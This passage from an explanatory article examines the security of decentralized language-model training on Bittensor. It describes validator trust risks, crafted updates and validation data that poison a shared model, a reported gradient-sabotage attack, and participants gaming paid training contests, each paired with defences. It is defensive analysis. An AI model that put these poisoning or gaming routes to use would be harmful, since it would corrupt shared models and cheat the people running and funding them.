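Normalisation limits what an unscored update can do, but it doesn't remove "not a number" values, and it creates them when an update is all zeros, because it divides zero by zero. The validator should reject all-zero updates and those containing "not a number" values before normalising, or one idle contributor sending zeros could ruin the model.

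### Trusting the validator

Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens. Several validators score contributors, and each puts up a stake it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. But in the version Lidin and colleagues described, only the validator with the largest stake publishes the list of top contributors and the location of the checkpoints that newcomers download. Anyone who took over that validator could fill all 15 places on the list with accomplices, and neither normalisation nor a median would help.

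A validator can also harm a run by breaking down. Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, a progress report by the operators of the 72-billion-parameter run, listed validator stability among the run's problems.

Having ordinary participants score updates creates a different risk. *SLVR* (2025), which has clients validate updates on their own private data, notes that attackers can craft that data to raise the scores of malicious updates and lower those of honest ones. Gauntlet's validators draw from a shared dataset, so contributors can't choose the test. To keep contributors from predicting it, an open run should draw its random sample only after all the updates have arrived, as Zeno did. Because contributors post their updates publicly, outsiders with enough hardware could also repeat the scoring and compare their results with the official list.

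### What payment deters

Gauntlet pays contributors in proportion to the square of their lead over the lowest score. A contributor who leads by 10 points earns 100 units, while ten accounts that each lead by one point earn 10 units in total. This discourages people from splitting their hardware across many accounts.

Payment schemes can also remove the incentive for crude cheating. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) tested a scheme that pays contributors according to how well their updates agree with those of others. No attack earned more than honest work. Sign-flipped updates earned clearly negative rewards, all-zero and random ones earned nothing on average, and stale ones earned less the older they were.

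Like a deposit, this doesn't deter a vandal, and an attacker whose updates score like honest ones gets paid while doing harm. Tradable tokens may also create a motive for sabotage, because someone who had bet on a fall in the token's price could profit from wrecking a prominent run. According to Own Your Mind, Bittensor's token rose 90% in March 2026, when Covenant-72B was in the news, and fell about 15% when the team behind that model left the network.

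### Sabotage and gaming in practice

The clearest public report of sabotage concerns the network that later trained Covenant-72B. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* says that on Christmas Day someone disrupted the entire network by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values, and that the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) dates the project's registration on Bittensor to October 2024, and the account of the attack predates the 72-billion-parameter run, so the year was almost certainly 2024. The attack was very crude, and a limit on the length of each pseudo-gradient would have stopped it. The same page also describes contributors who earned a good score, then switched off their machines and relied on their reputation.

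Gaming is much more common than sabotage in these accounts:

- After Covenant-72B, its team opened a contest for faster training code. Participants "broke" the first version within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*. The organisers later withheld all rewards whenever they detected an exploit, as TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explains.
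- In Gradients, another paid training contest, some participants found the test data and trained on it, and others copied the leaders. TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence* reports that the organisers responded by adding synthetic test data that participants could not identify.
- In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, strangers generate text from which a central trainer learns. Some wrote the text with a smaller, cheaper model and used the correct one only to produce the proof of work. The operators added a check on word probabilities and now ban cheats for about two hours. A cheat can still affect one six-minute window before detection, which did not destabilise training in their experiments.

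These participants wanted money, and they still found gaps within days or weeks. A saboteur with the same skill would probably find some too.

The Covenant team ended its work on Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute with Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the Gauntlet paper, whom it accused of suspending rewards to its projects. Steeves had not answered the allegations in detail when Own Your Mind published its account. Whoever is right, a run that pays its contributors can also stall if someone else controls the payments.

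Steeves then started a replacement, Teutonic, and described the old mechanism as "limited", according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. Contributors to Teutonic submit whole models instead of updates. A validator tests each model on 10,000 samples. If its loss is lower than the current leader's, it becomes the new leader and receives all the rewards. The first leader, in April 2026, had 0.9 billion parameters.

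This design removes averaging, so a bad submission loses and can't make the shared model diverge. But it gives up the benefit of pooling, because only the winner's work survives each contest. A challenger can also win by luck. Among several hundred challengers no better than the leader, the luckiest would appear to be ahead by about three times the noise in the test, so a challenger should have to win by more than that.
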